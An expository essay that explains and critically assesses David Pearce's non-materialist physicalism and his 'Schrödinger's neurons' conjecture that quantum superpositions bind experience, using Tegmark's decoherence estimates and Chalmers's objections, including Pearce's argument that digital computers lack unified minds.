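# David Pearce's non-materialist physicalism and the "Schrödinger's neurons" conjecture

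## What Pearce claims and the ideas needed to judge it

Non-materialist physicalism is a theory of consciousness by the British philosopher David Pearce. Pearce holds that the equations of physics leave nothing out, and that what they describe is experience. He also conjectures that neurons in different parts of the brain share quantum superpositions, each lasting less than a millionth of a billionth of a second, and that this is why a person has one unified mind rather than billions of separate, tiny experiences. He calls this conjecture "Schrödinger's neurons" and has proposed an interferometry experiment that could refute it.

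Pearce wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), an online manifesto for using biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. In 1998, he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Pearce publishes most of his work on his own websites.

The fullest statement of the theory is Pearce's *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, an online paper that he posted in September 2014 under the title *Does physicalism entail monistic idealism?* and updated in October 2016. He presented the argument in April 2016 at The Science of Consciousness, a conference in Tucson, Arizona. *Schrödinger's Neurons* (2016), a post on the blog Qualia Computing, gives the abstract of the talk and notes that the philosopher David Chalmers asked a question from the audience. Pearce restates the position, hardly changed, in the slides for a May 2026 talk in Berkeley, *Extending The Hedonistic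 Imperative Beyond Biology*. He thinks digital computers cannot have minds, but there he asks his listeners to believe this only if experiments confirm the conjecture.

### The vocabulary

When someone burns a hand, a neuroscientist can trace the signal from the skin to the spinal cord and on to the muscles that pull the arm away. The same account would seem to fit a creature that felt nothing. Chalmers called the task of explaining why there is also a feeling the "hard problem of consciousness". Philosophers use the word "qualia" for felt qualities, such as the hurt of the burn or the look of red, and "zombie" for an imagined creature that matches a human in body and behaviour but feels nothing. Pearce argues that if the usual picture of matter were right, everyone would be a zombie, so something in that picture must be wrong.

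Pearce thinks the mistake lies in materialism, which he distinguishes from physicalism. On his account, all physicalists agree that only the physical is real, that only the physical has causal power, and that no "element of reality" is missing from the mathematics of a finished physics. Materialists, he says, also hold that the physical is, in itself, not experiential. Pearce accepts physicalism but rejects that further claim. Other authors use these terms differently. The philosopher Galen Strawson calls himself a materialist in *Real materialism* (2002), but he means only that every real, concrete phenomenon is physical, and he counts experience among those phenomena.

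The rest of the vocabulary comes from quantum mechanics. A superposition is a weighted combination of alternative states of the same system. Take an electron that can reach a screen through a left slit or a right slit. Each route contributes an amplitude, a number with a size and a phase, where the phase is an angle like the position of a wave in its cycle. Write the two amplitudes at some point on the screen as ψL and ψR. The chance of the electron arriving there is

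|ψL + ψR|² = |ψL|² + |ψR|² + 2|ψL||ψR| cos θ,

where θ is the difference between the two phases. The last term is the interference. It makes light and dark bands on the screen, and a crowd of electrons that each took one definite route could not produce them. For this reason Pearce treats a superposition as one real state, and rejects the idea that it merely expresses ignorance about which route the electron took.

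Systems are entangled when their joint state can't be split into a separate state for each. For example, two particles that can each point up or down may share the joint state (up, up) + (down, down), with equal weights. Multiplying a state of the first particle, p·up + q·down, by a state of the second, r·up + s·down, gives two terms that the joint state lacks, (up, down) and (down, up), with weights ps and qr. Those weights are both zero only if at least one of p, q, r and s is zero, but then (up, up) or (down, down) disappears too.

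Decoherence happens when a system becomes entangled with its surroundings. Suppose an air molecule bounces off the electron differently on each route. The collision entangles the two, which multiplies the interference term by a factor that measures how similar the molecule's two possible states are. If the states are fully distinct, the factor is zero and the bands disappear. The superposition still exists, but it has spread into the surroundings, where in practice nobody can recover it. Decoherence is extremely fast in a warm, wet brain, which is the basis of the physicist Max Tegmark's case against quantum theories of mind.

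Unitary evolution is change by the Schrödinger equation alone, iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Hψ, where H represents the system's total energy. The equation is linear, so a superposition of two states evolves into the superposition of what each would have become. Textbooks add a second rule, that the state "collapses" to a single outcome on measurement. The physicist Hugh Everett dropped that rule in 1957. On his account, the measuring device and the experimenter join the superposition, decoherence stops its parts from interfering noticeably, and each part (a "branch") contains an experimenter who saw one definite result. Decoherence alone does not explain why measurements have single outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* stresses. It must be combined with an approach such as Everett's. Pearce adopts Everett's approach and accepts that his conjecture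 is false if superposition breaks down in the brain.

### The intrinsic-nature argument

Pearce's case that the physical is experiential runs in four steps.

1. Physics gives only structure. An equation such as F = ma relates quantities to one another. Mass, for a physicist, is whatever resists acceleration and attracts other masses, and the equations contain nothing further about what it is that does the resisting.
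2. Something must have that structure. Relations hold between things, and those things must be some way in themselves. Philosophers call this their intrinsic nature. Pearce borrows Stephen Hawking's image of the "fire" in the equations.
3. Experience is the one instance that anyone knows from within. If physicalism is true, a headache is a physical event in a brain. The person who has the headache knows something about that event that no measurement supplies.
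4. The simplest hypothesis is that all of it is experiential. The same fields make up brains and everything else. To give the rest of the world a second, non-experiential nature is to add an unknown, and to bring back the puzzle of how the one kind turns into the other.

Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington set out the core of this argument early in the twentieth century. In a passage that Strawson quotes, Russell wrote of the physical world that "it is only its mathematical properties that we can discover". Pearce also credits Michael Lockwood's *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989) and Strawson, who defends the third step, that to have an experience is already to know part of reality as it is in itself. Philosophers call this family of views Russellian monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, its proponents hold that certain properties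 underlie the structure that physics describes and that the same properties may at least partly constitute consciousness.

Pearce disagrees with most of the family about how much physics covers. Strawson thinks there may be physical phenomena that physics cannot describe, and he assumes for the sake of his argument that some of reality is not experiential. The philosopher William Seager, in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion* (2010), explores a view on which consciousness is entirely missing from the physical description. Pearce wants the physical description to leave nothing out, but the first step of his own argument is that physics gives only structure, so it is unclear in what sense physics is complete.

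Pearce proposes an exact match between experience and the mathematics. The texture of every experience corresponds to two numbers, an amplitude and a phase, at each point of "configuration space", the space of all possible arrangements of the world. Any two different experiences would then differ somewhere in the mathematics. So "complete" has to mean that the equations encode every fact about experience, not that someone could learn what red looks like by solving them. Pearce agrees that the only way to learn that is to have the experience. The completeness claim is much stronger than anything the four steps establish, because they leave open whether intrinsic natures vary in ways that make no difference to the structure.

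If the argument works, the hard problem would go away, since nothing non-experiential ever has to become experience. The pain of a burn could also make a person pull back a hand, because the pain is what the physical cause is in itself. A world physically identical to this one but without feeling would be impossible. But the argument doesn't explain how experience forms a mind. In an interview with Magnus Vinding, *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021), Pearce denied that a hydrogen atom, the cosmos or a person in dreamless sleep is a mind. He thinks most of the world's experience is what the psychologist William James called mind-dust, and he uses quantum superposition to explain how some of it joins together.

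### Three views that Pearce rejects

Pearce defines panpsychism as the view that the fundamental stuff of the world has experiential properties as well as physical ones, which he regards as a form of property dualism. On his own view, there is only one kind of property, and the stuff is experience. This contrast depends heavily on how panpsychism is defined. Chalmers's *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* defines "Russellian panpsychism" as the thesis that experiential properties play the roles physicists call mass, charge and so on. Pearce's view is very close to this, so objections to Russellian panpsychism apply to his view too, whatever he calls it. He seems to accept this, since he directly answers two of Chalmers's objections in his paper.

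Pearce believes that the physical world existed long before minds did and does not depend on them, unlike George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist, who held that things exist only in being perceived. Pearce's claim is about what the physical world consists of. He used to call the view "idealistic physicalism" but dropped the label because of the association with Berkeley, according to *Pearce in Tepoztlán* (Gómez Emilsson, 2026), an account of a talk he gave in Mexico in May 2026. (Andrés Gómez Emilsson reconstructed the session and edited the transcript with an AI model's help, so its wording is less reliable than that of the papers.) In the interview with Vinding, Pearce credits the replacement, "non-materialist physicalism", to the philosopher Grover Maxwell.

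Pearce proposes no new physical law, and he does not think consciousness can interrupt the Schrödinger equation. He accepts Everett's account, in which the quantum state never collapses. He therefore cannot agree with those writers on quantum mechanics who have suggested that a conscious observer collapses it.

### How far the argument goes

The second step is more open to dispute than it looks. Philosophers of physics distinguish two forms of structural realism, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* traces to James Ladyman in 1998. On the epistemic form, science can know only structure, while on the ontic form, structure is itself fundamental. If the ontic form is right, there may be no hidden nature to identify with experience. Many people find it hard to make sense of relations without things that stand in them. Pearce can reasonably agree, but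 he is then relying on contested metaphysics.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth does not follow. The first three show that physicists have never established that matter is non-experiential. Pearce acknowledges that the materialist assumption is "hugely plausible", but points out that nobody discovered it by experiment. This leaves his hypothesis possible without giving any evidence for it. Matter could also have a nature that resembles neither experience nor anything else people can conceive of.

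The one known sample also does little to show whether all matter is experiential or only some activity in brains is. We can take the sample only by introspection, which can reveal only experience. The chance of finding experience is therefore 1 on either hypothesis, so finding it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It refutes only the claim that nothing is experiential.

The remaining argument is simplicity, which gives Pearce some support. Physicists find the same fields inside the skull and outside it. If experience is the nature of the fields inside, it would be odd for identical fields outside to have a different nature. But the first step weakens this argument too. If physics gives only structure, two things with the same structure might still differ in nature, and no physical measurement would reveal the difference. *The Hard Problem of physics* (2017), on Peter Hankins's blog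 Conscious Entities, raises a related worry that nobody can investigate essential natures empirically, and that no known law of pure reason settles what they are like or whether they can change.

Biologists tend to raise a different objection. On the blog Why Evolution Is True, in *Philosopher thinks panpsychism (“all matter has mind”) is probably true* (2017), Jerry Coyne points out that organisms have many properties that their molecules lack, and asks for evidence that mind is different. Pearce's replies on Quora (2015) partly answer this. He accepts that life emerges from chemistry, because a biologist can in principle derive what living things do from what their molecules do, but says that no one has any idea how to begin such a derivation for the look of red. That is a fair description, and it counts against a quick appeal to emergence. But it doesn't show that a derivation is impossible,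 as the argument from simplicity must do to exclude materialism.

Chalmers raises a difficulty, the palette problem, that would remain even if all four steps held. Physicists recognise only a handful of fundamental properties. If each has one experiential quality as its nature, there are only a handful of basic qualities, and it is hard to see how they could add up to every colour, smell, sound and pain. Pearce discusses this as the argument from microphysical simplicity. Every electron has the same mass, charge and spin, so nothing in electrons seems able to account for the variety of experience.

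Pearce replies that the objection assumes the wrong physics. In quantum field theory, particles are excitations of more basic fields, and a field can take a vast range of values across space. If each value has its own experiential texture, the range of textures is also vast.

The reply supplies enough values, but it is less clear whether they vary in the right way. Temperature also takes endlessly many values, yet they differ only in being higher or lower, and the smell of coffee does not seem to differ from an itch in that way. Pearce can say that the state of many fields at many points varies in a huge number of respects at once. He is then relying on simple values combining into new qualities, and Chalmers began by asking how that could happen. Still, the objection is not decisive. Chalmers calls the case for its main premise inconclusive, since a few deep qualities might generate all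 the others, much as a few physical quantities generate the physical world.

Pearce concedes that he cannot work out particular qualia from the equations. He calls the missing key a "Rosetta stone" and compares the problem to the case of light. James Clerk Maxwell's equations contain no term for light, but they imply that electromagnetic waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second. That matched the known speed of light, which gave physicists strong reason to conclude that light is an electromagnetic wave. There is no comparable number for redness or pain. Without one, the claim that the equations encode all qualia does not predict which physical state feels like what, and the theory can be tested only through the separate conjecture about neurons.

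Pearce's own confidence is lower than his prose often suggests. Gómez Emilsson reports that, at the session in Mexico, Pearce put the probability of non-materialist physicalism at about fifty per cent and gave about the same to "something nobody has thought of yet". Taken literally, these figures leave almost nothing for materialism or dualism, so they are probably rough. The fifty per cent also covers only the claim about what the physical is. Pearce's full theory adds the conjecture about neurons, so it cannot be more probable than that claim alone. On Quora, Pearce described the theory as "utterly crazy and probably false – but worth falsifying".

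## Checking the argument that a unified mind needs quantum states

If the physical world consists of experience, so does the brain. Pearce still has to explain why a person has one experience of a scene rather than billions of tiny, separate ones.

### The binding problem

When someone watches a red ball roll across the floor, some neurons in the visual system respond to its colour, others to its outline and others to its motion. These neurons lie in different parts of the brain, yet the person sees one moving red ball. Pearce describes two forms of phenomenal binding. "Local" binding joins features into one object, and "global" binding joins objects into the experience of a single self.

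The term "binding problem" covers two questions. The first, about information, is how the brain keeps track of which features belong together, such as the red and the ball when a blue cube is also in view. A common proposal is that neurons responding to the same object fire in synchrony, which lets other neurons respond to them as a group. The second, about experience, is why anyone feels the redness and the roundness together. Pearce means the second, and in his Berkeley slides he calls synchrony "a mere restatement of the mystery".

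Pearce cites disorders in which binding partly fails as evidence that binding is useful to an organism. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. He imagines a grazing animal with both conditions. When a pride of lions approaches, it sees only one lion, which appears closer each time but never seems to move. Such an animal would not survive long today, but Pearce argues that it would have outcompeted rivals whose neurons were not bound at all, so natural selection could have favoured even weak binding.

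The disorders show that losing these abilities is disabling. They are weaker evidence that unified experience provides the abilities, because the patients lose information processing and experience together. Akinetopsia typically follows damage to an area that processes motion, so the patient may be unable to perceive motion at all rather than unable to combine it with other features. Simultanagnosia is a better example because the patient still sees each object whole. But the patient's brain no longer makes information about several objects available at once, and that alone could explain the difficulties.

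### The argument, premise by premise

Pearce accepted a short summary of his reasoning that Vinding put to him. Minds are unified and minds are physical, so some physical state must be unified in the same way, and only quantum-coherent states are. (In a coherent state, the phases of the components keep a fixed relation, so the components can interfere.) Written out with its assumptions, the argument has six premises:

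1. At any one moment, a person has a single experience with many parts.
2. Experience is the intrinsic nature of everything physical, including neurons.
3. Separate classical neurons, each with its own speck of experience, stay separate even when they fire in synchrony.
4. Nothing strongly emerges. Whatever a brain has must follow from its fundamental physics.
5. A quantum superposition is one state and not an aggregate of several.
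6. Nothing else in the brain's physics has that kind of unity.

Pearce concludes that phenomenal binding is the superposition of neurons. On this view, decoherence explains how experience loses its unity, as he thinks it does in dreamless sleep.

Pearce compares separate neurons to separate people. If many people each felt a pinprick at the same instant, he argues, they would not form a giant mind in agony, even if they also sent one another messages. He thinks the same is true of neurons, because gaps of about 3.5 nanometres separate them at electrical junctions and 20 to 40 nanometres at chemical synapses. William James had made a similar argument, in a passage Chalmers quotes, that if twelve men are each given one word of a sentence, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Pearce calls a system with tiny, separate experiences but no unified experience a "micro-experiential zombie".

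Pearce's rejection of strong emergence needs more defence than he gives it. A strongly emergent mind, unlike life, could not be derived from the physics of its parts. Pearce told Vinding that reality would then be "fundamentally lawless", but that doesn't follow. In the version Chalmers describes, extra laws of nature connect small experiences to large ones, so the world would be lawful but physics would be incomplete. Chalmers sees a different problem, which is that if physics already accounts for every movement of the body, an emergent mind would have no effect on those movements. Pearce wants pain to cause us to pull a hand from a flame, so he has good reason to avoid strong emergence.

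Materialists can reject the argument at an earlier step, by denying that neurons contain tiny experiences that need joining. Many would say a mind is unified when its information is jointly available for speech, memory and action. Pearce thinks this explains only why a brain behaves as if its features were bound. He concedes to Vinding that his conjecture may interest only people who already find the problem compelling.

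### Structural mismatch

Chalmers has an objection to views like Pearce's that the quantum conjecture is meant to answer. Chalmers sets it out as four claims that seem impossible to hold together:

- The structure of the tiniest experiences mirrors the structure of microphysics.
- Those tiny experiences make up human experience.
- Microphysics makes up the physical structure of the brain.
- Human experience does not have the structure of a brain.

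The ball appears in the visual field as a smooth, round, red patch, but the brain cells that respond to it are scattered and don't form anything round or red. Chalmers considers this mismatch one of the more powerful arguments against the family of views.

Pearce denies the last claim. He suggests that the mismatch is an artefact of instruments with only millisecond resolution. What they record as separate neurons firing in synchrony could be a rapid series of superpositions of those same neurons. He also thinks the visual field should be compared with the high-dimensional space in which the quantum state evolves, not with the brain's three-dimensional anatomy. If he is right, the neurons in superposition will be exactly those that process the ball's features, and his experiment would look for this structural match.

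Chalmers had considered a closely related idea, which he calls quantum holism. On this view, a human subject is an entangled system in the brain, and its experience is as fundamental as that of any particle. He takes the idea seriously but doubts that brains contain the kind of stable entanglement it requires. Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019) reproduces a passage in which he adds that structural mismatch is perhaps the biggest worry here too, because the quantum state of a brain is structured quite differently from experience.

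Finer timing does not address that worry. Pearce would have to show that some quantum state of neurons has the structure of an experience, such as a round red patch to the left of a blue one. He has not tried to do this. Even if experimenters found exactly the right neurons in superposition, they would know which features are present but would not have explained how those features are arranged in the visual field.

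According to Gómez Emilsson, Pearce recalls that Chalmers did not at first understand the conjecture when he heard it in Tucson, then said, "Well, that's completely crazy." This is a second-hand report of a remark made ten years earlier, and it includes no reasons for his view. The objections in Chalmers's paper are a better guide to what he thinks is wrong with the conjecture.

### Rival accounts of unity

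Tegmark rejects the problem itself. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, compares a thought to the vibration of a guitar string. One can describe the string by the position of every little piece of it, or as a sum of harmonics,

y(x, t) = a₁(t) sin(πx/L) + a₂(t) sin(2πx/L) + …,

where y is the sideways displacement at point x and time t, and L is the string's length. If the string sounds only its lowest note, every term but the first is zero. The single number a₁ then describes the motion of the whole string and belongs to no particular piece of it. Tegmark thinks that thoughts are similar, though much more complex, patterns of activity across the brain. Classical physics already allows for such patterns, so he sees no binding problem.

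Pearce would probably reply that the pattern is unified only for an observer. He says this about video game characters, which look whole to the player although the screen contains only separate pixels. James, too, held that a sum of parts exists only for a bystander. As Chalmers notes, most philosophers reject that claim, because molecules exist whether or not anyone is looking. A string's vibration doesn't depend on an observer either, since it moves the air even in an empty room.

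But a real pattern need not be a unified experience, and a change of variables doesn't show unity, because even unrelated objects can be redescribed this way. Two pendulums in different cities, with positions x₁ and x₂, can also be described by x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each new variable depends on both pendulums, but nobody would conclude that the pendulums form one thing. The guitar string has a better claim to unity because tension links its pieces and each harmonic evolves independently of the rest. Neurons also influence one another. The string example doesn't settle whether such links are enough, since Tegmark can say that they are all the unity a mind needs, while Pearce can say that linked parts are still parts.

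Some panpsychists accept specks of experience but deny that they must stay separate. In *Mental Chemistry* (2012), Coleman traces the real difficulties about combination to disputable assumptions and tries to solve the problem by dropping them. Chalmers judged that no proposed solution had won much support. That is a reason to doubt them all, but it is far from proof that classical parts can't combine.

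Electromagnetic theories of consciousness offer a rival physical basis for unity. Electrical activity in neurons produces a field that extends continuously across the gaps between cells, and according to these theories, this field unifies the mind. When Vinding asked why synchronous electromagnetic fields would not be enough, Pearce gave the example of an incoherent light source, whose amplitude and phase vary randomly, and concluded that electromagnetic fields aren't minds. His answer doesn't address the synchronous fields Vinding asked about.

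Pearce could object that a classical field is only a set of separate values at different points, and so is more mind-dust. But he also describes the quantum state as two numbers at every point of configuration space. His best defence is that each of those points is an arrangement of the whole system, so the state need not divide into one state per part. A stronger objection to the field theories is that electromagnetic fields also extend outside the skull and through every computer, so defenders of these theories have to explain where one mind stops. Pearce has a similar difficulty, which becomes clear when we ask what a superposition combines.

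### Superposition or entanglement

Pearce writes of superpositions of colour neurons, motion neurons and edge neurons, as if a superposition added features together. In quantum mechanics, it combines alternative states of one system. Let three neurons respond to the ball's colour, shape and motion, in that order, and write 1 for firing and 0 for resting. Leaving out the constants that make the probabilities add up to one, here are four states that the three neurons could be in:

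| State | What it combines | Superposition of firing patterns? | Entangled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | Nothing: all three neurons fire | No | No |
| (0 + 1)(0 + 1)(0 + 1) | Firing and resting, for each neuron separately | Yes | No |
| (1,1,1) + (0,0,0) | All three firing and none firing | Yes | Yes |
| (1,0,0) + (0,1,0) + (0,0,1) | Only colour firing, only shape firing and only motion firing | Yes | Yes |

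On the textbook account, all three neurons fire when someone sees the ball, so their joint state is (1,1,1). That state includes every feature, but it lacks the unity Pearce wants because each neuron has its own separate state. Putting each neuron into its own superposition of firing and resting does not help, because the neurons remain separate.

The state (1,1,1) + (0,0,0) does not split into three, but it combines seeing the ball with not seeing it. Tegmark uses superposition in this sense when he considers a neuron that is both firing and not firing, and an observer in a superposition of feeling happy and feeling sad. On Everett's account, decoherence turns such a state into two branches with a different experience in each, whereas Pearce needs the alternatives to be parts of one experience.

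The state (1,0,0) + (0,1,0) + (0,0,1) is perhaps the closest to Pearce's wording, but each of its components contains only one feature, so the three neurons never fire together. Pearce quotes the physicist Paul Dirac's remark that a superposed state has properties "in some vague way intermediate" between those of the original states, but something intermediate between red and moving is not both red and moving.

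Saying that a superposition is a single state is also not enough, because (1,1,1) is a single state too on Everett's account. Whether a state counts as a superposition depends on which alternatives one uses to describe it. In Tegmark's example of a spinning particle, an equal superposition of "up" and "down" is a spin that points sideways. Some physicists also deny that a quantum state describes an individual system. Marek Żukowski, in a passage that appears beneath Gómez Emilsson's account of the Mexico talk, takes it to describe a large collection of systems prepared in the same way. Pearce's premise therefore depends on his choice of interpretation.

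Entanglement would suit his purpose better. When neurons are entangled, the group has a definite state that no list of individual states can reproduce, and this is the feature on which Chalmers's quantum holism rests. But the change causes trouble for Pearce's account of how experience comes apart. Decoherence is itself a kind of entanglement. It turns (1,1,1) + (0,0,0) into

(1,1,1)E₁ + (0,0,0)E₀,

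where E₁ and E₀ are two different states of the surrounding water and ions. If entanglement binds, decoherence does not simply unbind the neurons. It binds them to their surroundings, and soon to much of the world.

Pearce accepts part of this. He told Vinding that entanglement is pervasive in nature and that the whole multiverse has an "ontological unity", although it is not a mind. So being a single physical state is not enough to make something a mind. Having entangled parts is not enough either, because the electron and proton in a hydrogen atom are entangled and Pearce denies that the atom is a mind. A rule requiring the parts to be strongly entangled with one another and hardly at all with anything outside would fit the universe best, because nothing is outside it. Pearce needs a rule that counts waking brains as minds but not atoms or the universe. He suggests that coherence is a matter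 of degree, but he gives no threshold.

### Why Pearce thinks digital computers have no minds

Pearce's case against digital minds starts from the fact that each bit in a computer has to be effectively 0 or 1. If the bits formed coherent superpositions, an ordinary program would not run. Pearce concludes that decoherence both makes digital computing possible and prevents digital minds. In his view, replacing every bit with a speck of experience would produce a micro-experiential zombie, and neither greater speed nor more complex code would change that. He applies this argument to large language models and to whole-brain emulations, which would copy a brain's workings in software.

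Pearce's conclusion that computer hardware contains only separate specks of experience has every weakness of the argument for quantum binding, and it has another problem. Pearce expects superpositions in neurons because he thinks quantum mechanics applies everywhere, but then they occur in computer chips too. If every superposition is a unified experience, chips have brief unified experiences. Pearce can answer that these would be random noise with no bearing on the program. That would still support the narrower conclusion that running a program does not create a mind that understands or feels what the program is about, but it would not show that the hardware contains only separate specks of experience.

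One can also doubt digital minds without accepting quantum binding. Vinding points out that someone could agree that a unified mind needs a unified physical state, be unsure which state that is, and still think today's computers are very unlikely to have it.

Quantum computers are different because they work by keeping superpositions coherent. Pearce says future ones will "perhaps" be unified subjects of experience. In the Berkeley slides, he asks whether they could support minds with a pleasure-pain axis, meaning minds that can suffer or enjoy things, and answers, "Maybe. But probably not". He told Vinding he would be surprised if pain and pleasure did not depend on properties of carbon and liquid water.

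Pearce also calls binding the "computational superpower" of animal nervous systems. He told Vinding that a person whose neurons were merely pixels of experience that communicated with one another would be helpless. Yet driverless cars track many moving objects at once, which people with simultanagnosia and akinetopsia cannot do. By late 2026, digital systems were also writing large programs and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If Pearce is right that these machines lack binding, none of those tasks requires it.

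This weakens Pearce's evolutionary argument. If a system can avoid predators and find food without unified experience, the usefulness of those abilities does not explain why unified experience evolved. Pearce could say that binding was the least demanding solution available to animals, but he would then need to show what it saves them. His claim that the machines are mindless is not refuted. He expects "quasi-superintelligences, but not alien minds", and he regards the methods that computers use in place of binding as workarounds.

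Pearce does name one task he thinks unbound machines can never perform, which is exploring what different kinds of experience are like. If they have no unified experience, this is true almost by definition, so it isn't independent evidence that binding improves computation. Pearce also accepts that his view does not by itself contradict the Church-Turing thesis, the principle that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

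## Checking the timescales against Tegmark's calculation

Pearce's conjecture requires groups of neurons to share superpositions, so it matters how long such a state could last. Tegmark estimated this for a single neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. He was mainly arguing against the mathematician Roger Penrose, who had proposed that the brain works as a quantum computer. In a paper published fifteen years later, Pearce accepts Tegmark's figures but not his conclusion.

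### One neuron, both firing and resting

A resting neuron pumps sodium ions out through its membrane, which leaves the inside about 0.07 volts below the outside. When the neuron fires, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises to about +0.03 volts. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting therefore has a great many sodium ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell.

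To count them, Tegmark treats the membrane as a capacitor, a thin layer with opposite charges on its two faces. An insulating sheath covers most of the axon, the long fibre that carries the signal, so ions cross only where the axon is bare. Their number is

N = π d L f ε₀ (U₁ − U₀) / (q h),

where d and L are the axon's diameter and length, f is the fraction that is bare, ε₀ is the electric constant, U₀ and U₁ are the voltages before and during firing, q is the charge of one ion, and h is the membrane's thickness. Tegmark takes d = 10 micrometres, L = 10 centimetres, f = 1/1000 and h = 8 nanometres. The bare area is then 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ square metres, and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ coulombs must cross each square metre, which makes 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ coulombs in all. Dividing by 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs per ion gives about two million ions, which Tegmark rounds to 10⁶. The true number is probably higher, because a real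 membrane stores roughly ten times as much charge as this formula implies, but extra ions only speed up decoherence.

Each ion constantly collides with water molecules and other ions. A collision decoheres the ion if it leaves a record of which side of the membrane the ion was on. How finely a particle can register position depends on its wavelength,

λ = 2πħ / √(3mkT) ≈ 0.03 nanometres,

where m is the particle's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is body temperature, 310 kelvin. The ion's two positions are about 10 nanometres apart, or roughly 300 wavelengths, so a single collision is enough.

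If each ion undergoes collisions at a rate Λ, the interference term for one ion shrinks as e^(−Λt). All N ions are inside in one half of the superposition and outside in the other, so a collision with any one of them distinguishes the halves. Multiplying the factors for all the ions gives e^(−NΛt), which falls to 1/e of its starting value in a time τ = 1/(NΛ). This time is about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for one ion and about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a million.

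Water molecules scatter an ion less strongly than other ions do, but they outnumber the ions by about 5,000 to one, so the two kinds of collision give similar results. Ions that never collide also contribute. A nearby ion feels a slightly different electrical force depending on where the sodium is, and this gradually entangles the two. Tegmark's results are as follows, with a comparison to one millisecond, roughly the time a neuron takes to fire:

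| System in superposition | Source of decoherence | Time (seconds) | How many times shorter than a millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Collisions with ions | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁷ |
| Neuron | Collisions with water | 10⁻²⁰ | 10¹⁷ |
| Neuron | A nearby ion | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10¹⁶ |
| Imaginary neuron with one ion crossing | Collisions | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10¹¹ |
| Microtubule (a protein tube inside the cell) | A distant ion | 10⁻¹³ | 10¹⁰ |

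Tegmark compares these times with brain processes that take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. He classifies a system as quantum-mechanical if its superpositions last long enough to affect what it does next. Superpositions in neurons are too short-lived by at least ten orders of magnitude. He concludes that the brain activity involved in thinking is classical, and that ordinary simulations of neural networks leave out nothing important by ignoring quantum coherence.

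The formula behind the collision figures treats each collision as instantaneous. This is doubtful, because molecules in water take some 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ seconds to change their momentum, about a million times longer than the decoherence time it gives. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, points out that coherence decays more slowly at first when the surroundings have a "memory" of this kind. The corrected time is √(τc τ), where τc is the length of the memory and τ is Tegmark's time. Dewan says this leaves the result for neurons effectively unchanged, but putting in τc = 10⁻¹⁴ and τ = 10⁻²⁰ seconds gives 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, a thousand times longer than Tegmark's time.

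This correction does not make the quantum brain that Tegmark was attacking viable, since 10⁻¹⁷ seconds is still a hundred trillion times shorter than a millisecond. His estimate for a nearby ion already includes the slower kind of decay and still comes to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, which is probably the safest of his figures for a neuron.

### Pearce's film

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that quantum states in microtubules last for up to about half a second and then collapse through a gravitational effect, and that each collapse is a conscious moment. Tegmark's times directly threaten that theory. Pearce's theory needs neither long-lived coherence nor collapse. He describes the mind as a rapid succession of superpositions, each a complete experience for as long as it lasts. He treats the short times that Tegmark uses to dismiss quantum theories of mind as a prediction to test.

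Pearce says that if Tegmark's figures are about right, a brain runs through from 10¹³ to more than 10²⁰ "frames" a second. He compares this to a film, which looks continuous at 24 frames a second and would look the same at a far higher rate. One millisecond of firing would contain between 10¹³ × 10⁻³ = 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ × 10⁻³ = 10¹⁷ frames. The lower figure comes from Tegmark's estimate for microtubules. Pearce's conjecture is about whole neurons, for which Tegmark's estimates give 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ frames per millisecond.

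Larger groups of neurons would have shorter frames, so the unity of a whole scene, which involves the most neurons, would be the briefest. If a thousand neurons were all firing in one half of a superposition and all resting in the other, about a thousand times as many ions would be in two places, and a frame would last about 10⁻²³ seconds.

Pearce anticipates the objection that perception is far too slow for this. People react to events after a tenth of a second or more, but he thinks the senses only select which superpositions occur, so this delay does not limit how short each one can be. He claims that experience is unified at a moment, but not that a self persists from one frame to the next. He says nobody notices a dropped or garbled frame because the other frames contain no record of it.

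These replies are reasonable up to a point. No one knows of a minimum duration for an experience, so short times alone do not refute the conjecture. But the film analogy is misleading. A cinema audience sees continuous motion because each viewer's visual system blends successive pictures, whereas Pearce's frames have no viewer, as he recognises when he warns against imagining a spectator inside the head. Each frame must therefore contain a whole experience by itself, including the experience of seeing something move. Yet in 10⁻²⁰ seconds a sodium ion at body temperature travels about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, hundreds of times less than the width of a proton, so nothing that neuroscientists would recognise as brain activity takes place within a frame.

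### Whether the frames exist

Like Pearce, Tegmark assumes that quantum mechanics holds in the brain, but he describes the superpositions there differently. He imagines someone who counts silently to three and then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. According to Tegmark, decoherence is so fast that the superposition of the two decisions decoheres while it is still forming.

By Tegmark's figures, about a million ions cross the membrane during firing, which takes between a tenth of a millisecond and a millisecond, so on average one ion crosses every 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ seconds. Each ion loses coherence in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, at least ten thousand times faster than that. By the time the next ion crosses, the surroundings already carry a record of where the last one went. Firing therefore never produces a superposition of a million ions that stays isolated from its surroundings for even 10⁻²⁰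 seconds. On Everett's account there is still a superposition of firing and resting, but it includes the surrounding water from the start, so the result is two branches rather than a frame in one mind.

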